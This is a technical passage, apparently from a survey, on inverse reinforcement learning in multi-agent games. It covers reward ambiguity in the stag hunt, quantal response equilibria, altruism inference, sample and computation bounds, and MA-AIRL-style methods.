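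With 15 simulated firefighters, the groups' weights matched 96.8% of their members' preferences on average, compared with 92.2% for an earlier algorithm. With 28 simulated drivers, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%. The drivers had 14 different value systems, which the method compressed into four to six groups. The average can be high even if the groups represent someone badly. If a method matched every preference of 27 drivers but only half of the last driver's, as random guessing would, it would still average 98%.

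Dividing people into groups is useful when each group can have its own policy, such as its own route planner. It doesn't determine how to make a decision that everyone must share, such as where to build a road.

### What gets harder with more people

The scale problem, hidden compromises and incentives to give misleading demonstrations can all arise with only two people. With three or more, a majority can also outvote a minority.

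With a larger group, the robot also has to compare more people's preference scales. If its errors in judging how carelessly each person chooses are independent, the errors will partly cancel out in a large total. They won't cancel if a whole subgroup chooses more carelessly than others, for example because its members find the interface confusing. The robot would then underestimate how much that subgroup cares about everything.

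An average gets harder for one person to manipulate as the group grows. If Ana lived with nine people who each wanted 20 minutes of cleaning, she would have to clean for seven hours a day to get the robot to clean for 60 minutes. But many people can each exaggerate a little, and the effects add up even if they don't coordinate.

It is harder to make a panel representative when the population is more varied. In a panel of 145, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about three seats. DemPO sets quotas for one attribute at a time, so a panel can match the population on age and on religion and still contain no young members of a small faith.

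## Why more agents make rewards more ambiguous

An AI system that serves several people needs to infer a reward function for each of them. This is harder when the people act together, because the system observes only a few of the joint actions they could have taken.

Freihaut and Ramponi extend the feasible reward set from one person to a Markov game. Suppose an observer knows every agent's policy and that these policies form a Nash equilibrium. The set then contains every list of reward functions, one per agent, under which no agent could gain in any state by changing only its own policy. These conditions compare an agent's policy with its alternatives while the other agents' policies stay fixed, so they don't determine what the agent would prefer if the others behaved differently.

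### Two hunters

In the stag hunt, two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt stag or hare. Suppose each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

An observer who always sees them hunt stag together learns that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. This gives one comparison per hunter, but each hunter has four payoffs. The table shows the true game and two others that Freihaut and Ramponi give as feasible. Both hunters have the same payoffs.

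| | Both hunt stag | Hunts hare alone | Hunts stag alone | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True game | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First alternative | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second alternative | 2 | 2 | −1 | −10 |

In the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. In the second, hunting hare together has a very low payoff, and there are two new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

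A single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so a machine with a correct reward function can learn any of them. With several agents, equilibria can differ in value, and a feasible reward function can add bad ones. Freihaut and Ramponi show how large the resulting loss can be in a game where two players each pick one of two actions. If their actions match, they earn 2 or 3 immediately and 1 at every later step. If their actions differ, they earn nothing at any step. After watching the players match on the first action, an observer can choose a feasible reward function under which mismatching is also an equilibrium. Agents trained on that reward function may settle on a mismatch. With γ = 0.9, each could then gain 11 or 12 in the true game by switching actions while the other does not, and the loss grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ).

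Observing every equilibrium of the true game would shrink the feasible set of rewards. But a group that has settled into one equilibrium gives no evidence about the others, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose n players have k actions each. As in the single-person case, each policy provides k − 1 numbers per state, so an observer who knows everyone's policy has n(k − 1). Each player's reward function has an entry for each of the kⁿ joint actions, so the observer has to infer n × kⁿ numbers.

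| Players | Actions each | Numbers observed per state | Reward entries per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 4 | 11 | 40 | 58,564 |

The last row describes one round of the investment game when each of the four players has 10 coins and can contribute anything from 0 to 10.

Part of the gap has no effect on behaviour. Adding an amount to a player's reward that depends only on what the others do does not change that player's best action. Leaving these amounts out reduces the 58,564 entries to 53,240 comparisons, which is still 1,331 for every number observed, because a player's preference between two contributions could differ for each of the 11 × 11 × 11 combinations of the others' contributions.

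Payoff amounts that don't affect behaviour still matter to anyone who wants to help the group. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) point out in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* that adjusting payoffs in this way preserves the equilibria but can change which outcome is best for the players overall. For example, suppose each hunter also gains 5 whenever the other hunts hare. Hunting hare together now gives each hunter 6, twice as much as hunting stag together, but their incentives haven't changed. An adviser who inferred the original payoffs from their behaviour would wrongly urge both to hunt stag.

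With a single person, a hidden preference about something they can't control, such as sunny mornings, is usually harmless. In a group, such a preference can matter because what one person can't control may be another person's decision.

### What noisy choices reveal

People's inconsistency makes the problem somewhat easier. In a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), every player is noisily rational and responds to what the others actually do, mistakes included:

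P_i(a) ∝ exp(β_i × Q_i(a))

Here Q_i(a) is the value to player i of taking action a, averaged over the others' policies. Play approaches a Nash equilibrium as the βs grow. Because each action sometimes occurs, its frequency shows how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. The observer therefore gets equations, rather than only the inequalities that a Nash equilibrium gives.

The preprint by Freihaut and Ramponi applies this to the stag hunt. The two hunters have the same payoffs, but β is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The first hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let x be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other hunter chooses stag, and y the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other chooses hare. For each hunter, the average advantage of stag equals the log-odds of choosing it, divided by β:

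First hunter: 0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78 / 0.22) / 0.5 ≈ 2.53

Second hunter: 0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89 / 0.11) / 1 ≈ 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 2.97 and y ≈ 1.03, close to the true values of 3 and 1. This rules out both alternatives in the table, because y is −1 in the first and −9 in the second. (The preprint calls 0.5 and 1 temperatures, but its numbers only work if they are inverse temperatures. It also gives one difference the wrong sign.)

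However, the four payoffs are still unknown, because x and y are only differences between them. The version in which each hunter gains 5 when the other hunts hare fits equally well.

The estimate of y is also sensitive to small changes in the hunters' rates. If the second hunter's rate had been 88% instead of 89%, the estimate would have been 2.21, more than twice the true value. The hunters rarely choose hare, so their behaviour reveals little about what each prefers when the other chooses hare.

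The calculation also requires the hunters to have identical payoffs, so that the second hunter's choices are further evidence about the first. If their payoffs could differ, the observer would have four unknown differences and still only two equations. The observer must also know both values of β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers rewards and a temperature together in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but only by fixing the overall size of the reward parameters beforehand.

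Coordination games can have more than one QRE when players choose carefully, although Freihaut and Ramponi favour QREs partly because they expect each game to have only one. Yang and colleagues give an example with two QREs at the same levels of noise. In one, the first player picks the first action about 5% of the time, and in the other about 99.7%. Similarly, if β is 5 for both players in the stag hunt, they may hunt stag almost always or less than 1% of the time. The observer's equations hold in either equilibrium, so inference can still work, but even someone who knew the payoffs perfectly couldn't predict which equilibrium a new pair of hunters would reach.

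### Recovering only an average

With two players and many states, let μ be the first player's policy and ν the second's. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the first player's reward function R must satisfy

Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = (1/β) log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P_ν(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the first sum runs over the second player's actions b, and P_ν gives the probability of each next state when the second player follows ν. The right-hand side is Cao and colleagues' formula for a single person, with the second player treated as part of the environment. The left-hand side is the first player's reward for action a, averaged over what the second player does. In general, this average is all that the first player's behaviour can reveal, and the usual single-person ambiguity about V still applies to it.

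An average is a poor guide to what someone will do when their partner changes behavior. Suppose the observer uses only the first hunter's equation, 0.89x − 0.11y = 2.53. Two of its solutions are x = 2.97, y = 1.03 and x = 2.72, y = −1. If the second hunter starts hunting hare every time, the first hunter will choose stag 37% of the time under the first solution and 62% under the second. Recording the original pair for longer would not help the observer choose between these solutions.

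Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a general version of this. They study a game in which a leader commits to a policy and a noisily rational follower responds. In some games, a leader that watches the follower respond to only one policy may choose a policy that is worse than the best by at least a fixed amount, however many responses it sees. They therefore have the leader vary its policy, choosing the variations that reveal most about the follower's rewards. Kleine Büning and colleagues' robot similarly locked and unlocked doors. The leader's loss then shrinks towards zero as it observes more responses. Bergerault and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated wildlife reserve, where rangers have to anticipate poachers.

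In the stag hunt, how precisely we can infer x and y depends on the hunters' policies. If the second hunter always hunts stag for a while and then always hunts hare, we can infer x and y separately from the first hunter's choices. An error of one percentage point in the first hunter's stag rate during the hare period would change the estimate of y by less than 0.1, compared with more than 1 in the earlier calculation, where the two hunters' policies were similar.

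Recovering a single person's reward function requires changing the environment. Freihaut and Ramponi likewise suggest changing the opponent instead. Under a rank condition like Rolland and colleagues', two opponents are enough to recover the first player's average reward up to a constant. But the theorem assumes that the average reward is the same against both opponents. This assumption is reasonable if the opponent only affects what happens next, like a housemate who moves the kettle. It fails in the stag hunt, where a new partner directly changes the average reward for hunting stag.

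When the evidence fits several reward functions, researchers can keep all of them as candidates. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, estimate the whole set of payoffs that could explain two players' actions. An auction designer could use this set to test a proposed rule. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a rank test for recovering the rewards of noisily rational players and returns a set of candidates when the test fails. *MA-UITD* (2026) instead chooses one representative reward function per agent that makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, without claiming that it is the true one. A single function is more convenient, but it hides the differences between candidates that matter when a partner changes.

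### Rewards that split into parts

The number of unknowns falls sharply if each player's reward is *separable*, meaning that it is a sum of one part for the player's own action and another for the other player's:

R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b)

With four players and eleven actions each, this gives every player 44 reward entries per state, one for each action of each player, for a total of 176 instead of 58,564. The part of a player's reward that depends on the other players' actions is the same whichever action the player takes, so it doesn't affect immediate comparisons between the player's own actions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that we can then recover those comparisons much as we can for one person, by observing two environments with the same opponent. The results also remain valid when the opponent changes.

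The part R_B is harder to recover. Freihaut and Ramponi state a condition under which different opponents would reveal it, but the condition differs between the main text and the appendix. Neither version can hold in a one-shot game, because how much a player likes the other's action never affects what that player does. R_B can influence behaviour only in longer games, where a player's actions help determine which states come next.

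Separability also rules out many interesting group situations. In the stag hunt, a hunter who chooses stag over hare gains 3 if the other hunter chooses stag and loses 1 if the other chooses hare. With a separable reward, the change would have to be the same in both cases. In the investment game, players who care only about their own coins have separable rewards under the strict egalitarian rule, because each coin contributed pays every player 0.4 coins regardless of other contributions. Their rewards are not separable under the liberal egalitarian rule, because what one player gains by contributing depends on how much the others have put in.

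### Separating altruism from self-interest

People who live or work together often care about one another, which gives any action another possible explanation. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agent i's total reward as

r_i(s, a_i) + λ_i × (average of the other agents' own rewards)

where r_i is the agent's own reward and λ_i is its altruism level. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly. This is a separable reward with far fewer unknowns. Four agents with eleven actions have 44 own rewards per state, plus four altruism levels that apply everywhere.

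Suppose a cook's choices show that passing an onion to her partner is worth 1 to her in total. This total is r + λv, where r is how much she enjoys passing it, v is what her partner later gains from having it, and λ is how much she cares about that gain. If v = 2, she may simply enjoy passing onions (r = 1, λ = 0), do it only for her partner's sake (r = 0, λ = 0.5), or enjoy it so much that she does it despite wishing her partner ill (r = 2, λ = −0.5). If passing an onion is worth nothing to her when she works with someone who has no use for onions (v = 0), then r must be 0, and only the second explanation fits her choices with both partners.

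The observer usually has to infer what the partners want as well, so it needs to see them play in different groups too. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that one extra agent can be enough. If a game needs n players and the observer has n + 1 agents, it can form three groups that together include every agent at least twice. If each agent's partners behave differently enough between its two groups, the observer can recover every agent's altruism level exactly and its own reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agents play a QRE with a known β, know one another's rewards, and are each equally altruistic towards all the others.

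Their main method drops the assumption of an exact QRE. It first infers each agent's policy from the recordings, then scores each combination of own rewards and altruism levels by how close those policies are to being noisily rational responses to one another. This avoids solving for an equilibrium for each combination.

They tested it on random games with three players, 512 states and five actions, drawing the players from a pool of four agents. Errors are scaled so that random guessing has an expected error of 1. The error in the altruism levels was 0.024 when 200 recordings were spread over the four possible groups, and 0.352 when all 200 came from one group.

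A second method, which does assume a QRE, had an error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. So varied groups are not always essential if the model of behaviour is right. Here it was right because the simulated agents did play a QRE. This method was also less reliable in games with four players.

The other experiment used a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Two of three simulated chefs worked at a time. One wanted to deliver dishes, one to cook them, and one to do both. Each was either selfish or slightly hostile to its partners. After inferring the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set anywhere from −8 to 8. The last column of the table shows the gap between the remaining chef's results with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards.

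| Method | Groups observed | Altruism error | Own-reward error | Error in chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With only one group, the new method was barely better than MAMQL at inferring altruism, so most of its advantage on this measure came from the varied groups. When the AI partner used the rewards MAMQL inferred, making it more altruistic did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made that chef worse off, because the partner was acting on wrong estimates of what the chef wanted.

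All the chefs were programs that matched the altruism model. Real people may be generous to one colleague and resent another, or may not know what their colleagues want. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave larger environments to later work.

### Groups of people and AI agents

An AI agent adds to the number of joint actions just as another person would, so it makes each person's reward function harder to recover. But its designers know its policy and can change it, which they can't do with a person. The results of Bergerault and colleagues suggest that designers could gather evidence about people's reward functions by varying the AI agent's behavior over time and watching how people respond.

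An assistant that follows the same policy in every household would be much less informative. If each household had one person and one assistant, data from a million households would still show only what people prefer given that assistant's habits. An update to the assistant could then make the predictions fail, as happened with the hunter whose partner switched to hare. Deliberately varying the assistant's policy would help, but people need time to notice and adapt to each change, and some changes would make the assistant less useful while they last.

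Altruism also complicates inference, because people may not care about a machine's reward as they do about a colleague's. If so, a model with one altruism level per person would lead to wrong inferences from their behaviour in groups of people and machines. Separate levels for people and for machines would be more realistic, but would probably require observing each person in more combinations of the two.

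Experiments like those in Democratic AI could supply some of this variety. In the 2022 elections, each player met two referees but kept the same three companions throughout. A player who contributed little may have been selfish, or may have been reacting to companions who contributed little themselves. Reshuffling the groups between games would help separate these explanations, but it would also make the votes noisier, since a player might prefer one referee only because they had more generous companions under it.

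## How data and computation grow with agents and interactions

Extra agents make rewards more ambiguous and increase the samples, computation and people's time needed to find out which rewards fit. These three requirements grow at different rates, and they also depend on what is being scaled up. Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks*, treat the number of agents and the length of the task as separate problems. Co-training adds a third factor, the number of times that people and AI systems adapt to each other.

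### A bound on samples, term by term

Freihaut and Ramponi calculated how many samples are enough to estimate the feasible reward set of a Markov game to within an error ε. A sample here is one answer from a simulator. The observer picks a state and a joint action, and the simulator returns a next state. The observer samples every combination equally often. If the agents play a Nash equilibrium without randomising, the number of samples needed is at most on the order of

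γ² R² × |S| × |A₁| × … × |Aₙ| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where |S| is the number of states, |Aᵢ| is the number of actions open to agent i, and R is the largest reward possible in one step. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

The action counts multiply because the observer has to learn where every joint action leads. The remaining factors, apart from |S|, give N, the number of samples needed for each combination of state and joint action. With N samples, the estimated probabilities of the next state are off by roughly 1/√N. That error distorts the estimated value of future rewards, which can be as large as R / (1 − γ), and it accumulates over about 1 / (1 − γ) steps. The final error is therefore about γR / ((1 − γ)²√N). Setting this equal to ε and solving for N gives the remaining factors.

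In a kitchen with 100 states, five actions per agent, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, each combination of a state and one action per agent needs about 8,100 samples. With two agents, there are 2,500 combinations, which need about 20 million samples in total. With ten agents, there are about 977 million combinations, which need about 8 trillion samples.

| Change | Bound multiplied by |
|---|---|
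| Twice as many states | 2 |
| Half the error | 4 |
| One more agent with five actions | 5 |
| Ten such agents instead of two | 390,625 |
| γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9 | about 10,000 (12,100 including the γ² term) |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agents look about 100 steps ahead instead of 10, so this row shows the effect of longer episodes. Part of the increase arises because the largest possible total reward also rises tenfold, which makes an error of 1 a stricter target. If ε grows in the same proportion, the factor falls from 12,100 to 121. No similar adjustment reduces the increase from adding agents.

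Very few of these samples have to come from people. Because the agents don't randomise, the observer needs to see each agent act only once in each state, which takes 1,000 observations for ten agents in the kitchen. A designer who wrote the rules of the game already knows where every joint action leads, and so doesn't need the samples counted by the enormous term.

A small ε means only that the estimated set of reward functions is close to the true feasible set. In the stag hunt, the true set still includes games in which hunting hare together is a disaster, and more samples would not rule them out.

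### The penalty for rare actions

Real people vary their choices. For two noisily rational players, Freihaut and Ramponi derive a similar bound with an extra factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is a lower limit on the probability of any action by either player in any state. The factor arises because, to work out the reward for one pair of actions, the observer has to divide by the probability that the other player takes their part of the pair. This can magnify errors by about 1/Δ², and the number of samples needed grows with the square of that magnification.

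In the stag hunt with stag rates of 78% and 89%, the rarest action has a probability of 11%, so the factor is about 6,800. The factor rises quickly as people make fewer mistakes. If two options differ in value by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time, and the factor is about 190. A person with β = 5 picks it 0.7% of the time, and the factor is about 500 million.

The bound on the data needed for careful players includes a large penalty that the bound for perfectly rational players does not, because the two bounds have different targets. Using the equations from noisy choices requires precise estimates of how often people take actions they rarely choose, while the inequalities from a Nash equilibrium define a looser set of possible preferences.

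*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* finds that the number of samples needed also depends on the features used to describe rewards. If two features nearly duplicate each other, as when the fast roads are mostly the ones that save fuel, the observer needs more samples to tell their weights apart.

### Whether exponential growth is avoidable

These are upper bounds for one way of sampling. They show that a certain number of samples is enough, but without a lower bound, we can't rule out that a better method would need far fewer.

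For a single agent, one exists. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case any method needs on the order of

H³ |S| |A| (log(1/δ) + |S|) / ε²

samples to estimate the feasible reward set, where H is the number of steps in an episode and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Equal sampling achieves this up to logarithms, so with one agent it is about as good as any method can be.

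Freihaut and Ramponi don't prove a matching lower bound for games, but they cite a 2023 result on two-player zero-sum games. In that result, the number of samples needed depends on |A| × |B|, the product of the two players' action counts, if the learner doesn't know the rewards while sampling, as is true of an observer doing IRL. This is decent evidence that the product is unavoidable for two players, but weaker evidence for games with ten.

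How much an observer has to sample also depends on what the observer wants to find out. To check whether some rewards make the observed behaviour an equilibrium, the observer only has to consider one agent deviating at a time. With ten agents and five actions each, this means 41 joint actions per state (the observed one and four alternatives for each agent) instead of 9.8 million. The other joint actions matter for predicting what happens when several agents change their actions at once. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound covers this harder task because it accounts for every equilibrium of the estimated game.

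Weaker notions of equilibrium can also help. In a *correlated equilibrium*, an adviser draws a joint action at random and privately tells each agent their part, and no agent gains by ignoring the advice. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) shows how to find utilities (rewards) that are consistent with a given correlated equilibrium. The method takes polynomial time if a few parameters describe the utilities.

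Congestion games meet this condition. If ten drivers choose among five roads, and the travel time on a road depends only on how many drivers use it, 50 numbers describe the whole game. Ten unrestricted payoff tables would have about 98 million entries. The data requirement is also modest. For each driver, the observer compares each recommended road with each of the other four, averaging over the recorded days. The precision of these 200 comparisons depends on the number of days, not on the number of possible joint actions.

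The result in this example depends mostly on the description being short, and the observer has to know its form beforehand. Inferring the structure as well, such as which players affect which others, is NP-hard in general.

An observer who can recommend actions to the agents can also learn from which agents follow the recommendations. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026), a moderator does this repeatedly. If the agents are noisily rational, the moderator can learn their utilities up to a positive affine transformation, so only the scale and zero point of each agent's utility remain unknown.

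### Copying a group instead of explaining it

Imitation doesn't require inferring rewards, so it shows which difficulties come from having several agents. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that try to copy two players in a zero-sum Markov game. Copying recorded behaviour works well for one agent given enough data, but the paper proves that with two, every method that uses only a fixed set of records fails in at least one game, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how the game works.

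Records of people's behaviour contain no direct evidence of how they would act in situations that never arose. For example, if a couple always share the washing-up, the records don't show what either would do if the other stopped. A machine that has copied one of them may therefore respond badly if its partner stops, and a partner could exploit that.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the problem in a game with only three states. Player 2 chooses between a quiet state, where nothing happens, and a contest that favours player 1. At equilibrium player 2 always avoids the contest, so the records contain no examples of how player 1 would play it. Against a machine that has copied player 1 from these records, player 2 may do better by entering the contest.

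The coefficient C_max measures this problem by comparing how often a state can come up after someone deviates with how often it appears in the records. If a player can always force a state that appears in 1% of the records, C_max is at least 100. In the worst case, any method that relies on fixed records needs at least on the order of C_max / ε² of them. This lower bound applies to imitation, not reward inference.

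Asking the players what they would do in unfamiliar states removes the dependence on C_max. The first efficient method to rely only on these questions needed up to 1/ε⁸ of them, so halving the error ε multiplied the bound by 256. The later paper reduced the bound to 1/ε², the best possible dependence on ε, so halving the error multiplies it by only 4.

The action term in *Learning Equilibria from Data* is more encouraging. It depends on the largest number of actions available to any one agent, because each agent's calculation treats the others as part of the environment. The paper only sketches the version for more than two players, but the sketch suggests that learning to imitate a group need not become exponentially harder as the group grows.

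These rates are poor guides to how much data a real task needs. The 1/ε² bound also contains the factor H⁷ |S|³ |A|³, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 100 states, five actions and ten steps. No person could answer that many questions, and a real task might need very few.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that in games with n players, a machine can be open to exploitation even if it matches the recorded behaviour exactly. If every expert has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, the loss from a copying error grows only in proportion to n. This guarantee may fail in the investment game under the liberal egalitarian rule, because contributing everything is not always dominant there, as it is under the libertarian rule.

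### Solving a game for every guess

Even with enough data, an IRL algorithm may have to repeat a slow calculation many times. With several agents, as with one, it guesses preferences, predicts the resulting behavior and adjusts the guess, but each prediction requires solving a game.

A search that needs 1,000 adjustments takes about 17 hours if each solution takes a minute, but almost three years if each solution requires training a team of agents for a day. Co-training adds an outer loop, because the algorithm has to fit new behaviour each time people adapt.

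Solving a game means finding an equilibrium, and no efficient general algorithm is known. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find.

A solver can also find the wrong equilibrium. If two people hunt stag and the algorithm has guessed their rewards correctly, the solver may still predict that they will hunt hare. The prediction error is then large, so the algorithm replaces the correct rewards with wrong ones.

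Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, use a language model to design rewards for simulated cooks. The model writes several candidate reward programs, the cooks learn from scratch under each valid one, and the model uses the results to write more. Ten generations of five candidates would require up to 50 full training runs. The system doesn't infer anyone's preferences, since it judges candidates by how well the team does its task, but an IRL method that retrained agents for every candidate would need the same amount of training.

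Many methods save time by adjusting the policies only slightly after each change in the rewards. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, explain why this is unstable. Training changes the reward function to separate the experts' behaviour from the machine's and changes the policies to reduce that difference, so each update alters the objective of the other. With one agent, a single function can represent both the reward and the policy, so the two don't have to be trained against each other. Extending this directly to a team is intractable because the value of each state involves a sum over all joint actions, which has 9.8 million terms for ten agents with five actions each. Splitting the function among the agents avoids the sum.

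Kuleshov and Schrijvers avoid the loop by working directly from the equilibrium conditions, without solving the game. But predicting behaviour under a new rule still requires solving it. Democratic AI avoided both calculations by using virtual players that predicted contributions directly.

Games in which one player moves first are easier in this respect, because the follower only has to respond to a fixed policy. Noisy choices can help the observer in these games, as they did in the stag hunt. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) gives an efficient method for learning the rewards of an imperfectly rational follower, although similar problems with a perfectly rational follower can be intractable.

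Methods for general games with many players were still limited in 2025. In another paper called *Inverse Game Theory*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier methods as either restricted to specific games or hard to scale to more players.

### Why people's time is the hardest cost to reduce

Simulators and processors get cheaper, but people still have to spend time playing. Unless the same people return, the number of people a co-training study needs is the number per round times the number of rounds. HCMD-zero, for example, used 1,656 people over seven rounds.

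The sample bounds have no term for the number of rounds because they assume that everyone's policy is fixed. In co-training, each update to the AI system can change how people act, so older data may no longer reflect their current behavior. Suppose a designer needs the equivalent of fresh data from 300 people in every round, and existing data lose a fixed share of their value with each update. If the data keep 90% of their value, 30 new people per round are enough once the process is under way, because earlier rounds supply the rest. If the data keep half their value, each round needs 150 new people, and if they keep none, it needs 300. Over 20 rounds at these rates, the total is 600 people if the data keep 90% of their value and 6,000 if they keep none.

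Nobody can yet measure this loss reliably. HCMD-zero's models predicted later rounds less accurately than earlier ones, but the mechanism, the people and the models had all changed by then, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the mechanism alone.

Old data should remain more useful for IRL than for imitation, because a person's reward function may stay the same when their behaviour changes. If it does, records of how the person responded to earlier versions of the system add variety that data from a single version lacks. To use these records, the observer must know what the system was doing at the time and whether the person had finished adapting to it.

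Spending more money can't shorten the process much either. A designer can recruit everyone for one round at once, but the next round can't start until the system has learned from the previous one. If people need a week to get used to each version, 20 rounds take at least 20 weeks.

Data is also harder to collect from larger groups, because their members have to take part together. Urgun and Gungor note that coordinated, high-quality demonstrations by several agents are often too expensive to collect. If each participant has a 5% chance of dropping out, a group of four finishes intact 81% of the time, but a group of ten only 60% of the time. Larger groups also provide fewer independent results from the same number of people, because people in the same group influence one another. A thousand people make 250 groups of four but only 100 groups of ten.

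### Judging one agent's share

Rating a group's behaviour takes people less effort than demonstrating it, but Urgun and Gungor point out that the ratings are often noisy or inconsistent, and that it is unclear how much each agent contributed. Working out each agent's contribution is called the *credit assignment* problem.

Part of the problem would remain even with perfect raters. Suppose a dinner is worth 10 if the person cooks and the robot shops, and 0 if either doesn't. Without the robot, all 10 would be lost, so the robot seems to have contributed 10. The person seems to have contributed 10 for the same reason, and the two contributions add up to twice the value of the dinner. If either could have made the dinner alone, nothing would be lost without the other, so both contributions would be 0.

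The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, assigns credit in such cases by averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined the group. It gives the person and the robot 5 each, but calculating it requires knowing what every possible subgroup would have achieved. Ten agents have 1,024 possible subgroups, counting the empty one, and the rater has seen only one of them at work.

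Ratings also become noisier as the group grows. A designer could test whether a change in one agent's behaviour was an improvement by comparing ratings of the group before and after the change. Variation in the other agents' behaviour adds noise to this comparison. If the agents vary independently and by similar amounts, nine others add nine times as much variance as one, so the comparison needs about nine times as many ratings.

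Democratic AI largely avoided this problem because each game had only one machine to judge. Players compared two referees, and differences between the other players in their groups averaged out over hundreds of groups. If a second AI system had advised the players on how much to contribute, a vote for "referee A" could have reflected a preference for the referee, the adviser, or the way the two worked together. Separating these effects would have required testing different pairings of referee and adviser and recruiting more people for each pairing.

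## Methods for inferring rewards in large groups

Methods for larger groups reduce the number of unknowns by restricting what each agent's reward can depend on. This makes the calculations feasible but rules out some preferences that people may have.

### One discriminator per agent

Most later work builds on *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019), which extended adversarial IRL to several agents. Its method, MA-AIRL, learns a reward function and a policy for every agent from recordings of experts acting together. It needs a simulator in which a group of learning agents can practise, and it assumes that each expert responds to the others in a noisily rational way, much as in a quantal response equilibrium.

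Each learning agent has its own discriminator, which tries to tell its behaviour from that of the matching expert. To stop the inferred reward from vanishing once the agent matches the expert, MA-AIRL fixes the discriminator's form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the learning agent's current probability of taking action a in state s, and f is the function that training adjusts. The agent learns to maximise the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π.

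Suppose an expert picks action A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the learning agent picks each 50% of the time. The best discriminator sets exp(f) equal to the expert's probability for each action, so the agent's reward is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 for A and ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92 for B. The agent shifts towards A until it also picks A 80% of the time. Both rewards are then zero, but f still differs between the two actions by ln 4, or 1.39, the same answer as for one person choosing between A and B.

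In tasks with several steps, f also includes the value of reaching the next state. MA-AIRL therefore splits it into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the inferred reward, and h accounts for potential-based shaping. Behaviour in one environment isn't enough to separate g from h, so g is only one candidate from the feasible reward set.

### Reusing old experience

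In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) tried to extend MA-AIRL to larger groups, as it had worked only with small numbers of agents. In their version, the agents practise by learning repeatedly from stored attempts, rather than only from their latest ones as in MA-AIRL. It also replaces the agents' separate critics, the networks that estimate how good an action is, with a shared one. An attention mechanism in this critic gives more weight to the agents that matter most for each estimate.

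The small tests had two or three agents. The large ones had 8, 12 or 16, half of them "rovers" that could move and half "towers" that could not. Each tower knew where its rover should go and had to send it messages. In the large tests, the new version learned much faster than MA-AIRL, and its speed hardly changed as the group grew, while MA-AIRL slowed down. The new version's number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of agents. Jeon and colleagues describe MA-AIRL's parameter growth as exponential, but it should be more like the square of the number of agents, because MA-AIRL uses separate critics that each take in every agent's data.

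The researchers tested the rewards themselves by training new agents on them and comparing the agents' scores with the experts'. With 16 agents and 50 demonstrations, the new version gained 56.3 over an older imitation method on their relative scale, compared with 32.9 for MA-AIRL. The new agents still did worse as the group grew.

Results in the large tests were best when each discriminator received only its own agent's observations and actions. This keeps its input small, but the reward it produces can't depend directly on what the other agents are doing at that moment. In the stag hunt, such a reward gives hunting stag the same value whatever the other hunter does, so it would be wrong for a hunter with a new partner. Discriminators that received every agent's data could represent this dependence, but they learned far more slowly in the large groups.

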